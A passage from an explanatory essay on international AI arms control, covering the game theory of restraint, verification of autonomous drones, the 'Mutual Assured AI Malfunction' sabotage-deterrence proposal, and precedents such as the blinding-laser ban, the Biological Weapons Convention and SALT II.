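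| Chance of discovering a rush in time | Lone rusher expects | Restrained side expects | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival restrains exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | Never |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11% |

Good verification reduces what a country can gain by cheating and protects the country that does not cheat, so a government needs to trust its rival much less.

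Limits on autonomous drones are hard to verify for the same reasons as human control of nuclear launch. An engineer can change the software after an inspection, and an inspector who reads the code could learn how to defeat the system. Records of a drone's past attacks would show whether an operator approved each one, but the owner would have to preserve them and an enemy would have to believe they were genuine.

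The calculation also depends on the other side being able to catch up. A country that has kept an autonomous mode ready but switched off could respond to a violation within days, whereas one that has done no research might need years. A ban on use that allowed research would therefore be easier to sustain than a ban on all development, though it would also let both sides abandon restraint quickly in a crisis.

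### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, propose that states restrain each other by force where they cannot rely on agreement. They argue that a state with vastly more powerful AI than its rivals would threaten their survival, either by using the AI against them or by losing control of it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

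The threats would escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, corruption of the models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. In game-theoretic terms, sabotage lowers what a state can expect to gain by racing ahead alone. Sabotage needs no treaty or inspectors, and large data centres are easier to find than software on a drone.

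The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. A state that overestimated a rival's progress might attack a harmless project, and one that underestimated it might act too late. It is also unclear what would justify an attack. AI improves through many small steps, some of them on computers that also serve hospitals and banks, so rivals could disagree about when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance.

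Better defences against sabotage could make the standoff more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents covert sabotage and cyberattacks as alternatives to bombing, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to them, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Companies still have good reasons to build these defences, which also stop thieves and spies.

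A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre may not be credible. Suppose doing nothing leaves a state with 0, while an attack has an even chance of restoring the balance, worth 2, and otherwise changes nothing. The attack is then worth 1 on average. If a war would subtract 20, a 5 per cent chance of starting one cancels the benefit. Supporters of such threats can reply that falling far behind would be as bad as losing a war. If doing nothing left the state with −20, attacking would look better than waiting as long as the chance of war was below 55 per cent. The threat would then be much more credible, but governments might carry it out on weak evidence.

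*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the sabotage of German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents. None of these cases resembles an attack on American or Chinese data centres. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and North Korea kept building its arsenal. Under this theory, Trump's boast of a year's lead over China should invite sabotage. No such attack is publicly known, but a successful covert one might look like an engineering failure.

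Even if the standoff worked, it would restrain only the largest AI projects, not a small team that could program a drone with ordinary computers.

### Past limits on weapons that were hard to inspect

States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held without inspections. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they lost little by giving up these lasers. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions could last for the same reason among states that feel secure.

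The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when one side values a weapon more than the other does. It had no inspection system, and a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it saw little use for them given its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia admitted only in 1992. States would be more tempted to conceal autonomous drones than the United States was to conceal biological weapons, because an army can use drones every day and aim them at a single vehicle.

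Negotiators partly solved the problem that satellites could not see through a missile's nose cone to count its warheads. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, a missile counted as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them, regardless of how many the individual missile carried. The treaty never entered into force, but both countries broadly observed its limits for several years.

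Governments could adapt that rule by counting every weapon model that had ever attacked a target with no operator involved as autonomous, whichever mode its owner claimed to use. The rule would work best for large uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft, because rivals can watch their trials and there are few enough to count. It would be of little use for small drones like those in Ukraine, which factories build in huge numbers and engineers can reprogram overnight.
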